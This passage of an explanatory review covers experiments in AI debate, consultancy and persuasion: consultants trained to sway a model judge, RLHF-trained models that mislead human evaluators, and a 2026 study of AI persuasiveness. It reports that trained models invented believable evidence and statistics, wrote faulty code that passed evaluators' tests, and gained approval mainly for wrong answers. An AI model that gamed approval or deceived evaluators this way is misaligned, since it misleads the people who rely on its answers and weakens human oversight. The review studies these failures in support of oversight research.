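Training can go further than selecting the best of 16 arguments, because it changes which arguments the model writes. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the same kind of reading task. The consultant wrote pairs of alternative speeches and learned to prefer whichever left a model judge more confident in the consultant's answer.

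The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. It was trained this way because the ordinary version agreed with the consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant was trained to persuade. The new judge was much warier and at first agreed only 36% of the time. By the end of the consultant's training, it agreed 50% of the time but was no more accurate. Its accuracy averaged 68% across the stages of training.

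If accuracy stayed at 68%, the share of correct consultants the judge followed rose from 54% to 68%, and the share of incorrect ones rose from 18% to 32%. Both rose by 14 points, so the consultant had learned to be more convincing whether or not it was right. These numbers are close to the first two rows of the table for the invented judge. This judge started out too sceptical, so it could become more trusting without losing accuracy, which would explain why accuracy held steady here but fell in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Training went much further in Wang's later experiment, where some judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong solution.

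The trained consultant's methods were crude. It quoted the story less after training, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Models trained for debate nearly doubled the amount they quoted. The consultant's new skill also carried over poorly to a different judge. Over the course of training, debaters' success with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with an ordinary GPT-4o judge, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Since the consultant's skill transferred poorly between two OpenAI models, it may transfer no better to human judges.

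Comparing a consultant for each answer removed much of the problem. A general gain in persuasiveness does little harm when both sides have it. When the judge scored each consultancy separately and Arnesen and colleagues combined the scores, accuracy rose to 72%. When the judge read both consultants' speeches together, accuracy rose to 75%, close to the 77% for debate, although neither consultant could reply to the other. The invented judge would also score about 75% if it heard a consultant for each answer and picked the more convincing one.

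### Models trained on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models using a proxy for human approval as the reward, then tested them on people. They trained Meta's Llama 2 7B to answer questions from the QuALITY dataset and argue for its answers. One version was trained with a reward model that imitated the human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, and another with a reward model based on ordinary chatbot users' preferences. A third model learned to write programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because pilot participants had relied on simple tests of their own.

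This was closer to open consultancy than to assigned consultancy, because the model chose its own answer. The 35 people who checked the reading answers could see the passage but had only three minutes, and passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run it.

Training made the models more convincing but barely more correct. If correctness did not change at all, the published approval and error rates show where the extra approval went:

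| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Change in approvals of correct answers | Change in approvals of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitating human verdicts | 41%, 65% | −5 points | +11 points |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 47%, 70% | +1 point | +8 points |
| Programming | 30%, 48% | 0 points | +14 points |

The last two columns are shares of all answers, so they are smaller than the rises in the second column, which cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Almost all the extra approval went to wrong answers. This is worse than a uniform gain in persuasiveness, which would have raised approval of correct answers too. People seem to have become less able to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

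The trained models gave evaluators fewer clues that an answer was wrong. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case it made up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

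The flaw in the reward seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

Together, these 2024 experiments suggest that the outcome depends on whose approval the advocate learns to win. Arnesen and colleagues' consultant learned habits that suited one model judge. An advocate trained with a reward model that imitates people's verdicts can learn to exploit people's weaknesses, even if no person sees its arguments during training. Developers commonly train chatbots this way, but the experiments' short time limits and small models make it hard to say how large the effect would be in current products.

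### Changing opinions without a right answer

Recent models are very persuasive, but much of the evidence concerns opinions, where a change of mind is not necessarily a mistake. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK how far they agreed with a policy position, both before and after a chat with an AI or a person who argued for it. On a 100-point scale, AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence. Neither experiment measured how often people believed something false.

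The experiments help explain why the AI was more persuasive. It wrote 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Words of extreme certainty did not explain the advantage, since the AI used fewer of them than people did. This differs from what Liu and colleagues found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

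People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). These people had no quotation checker and no reward for spotting errors, so a judge in a consultancy might do better. But if the number of claims makes an argument convincing, a more fluent advocate will benefit whether it is right or wrong, as in the table for the invented judge.

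Most of the change in opinion was temporary. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a consultancy, the judge gives a verdict right after the argument, when its influence is greatest. Most consultancy experiments also cap the consultant's length. If the AI's main advantage is how much it writes, people may be easier to mislead in an ordinary chat, which has no such cap.
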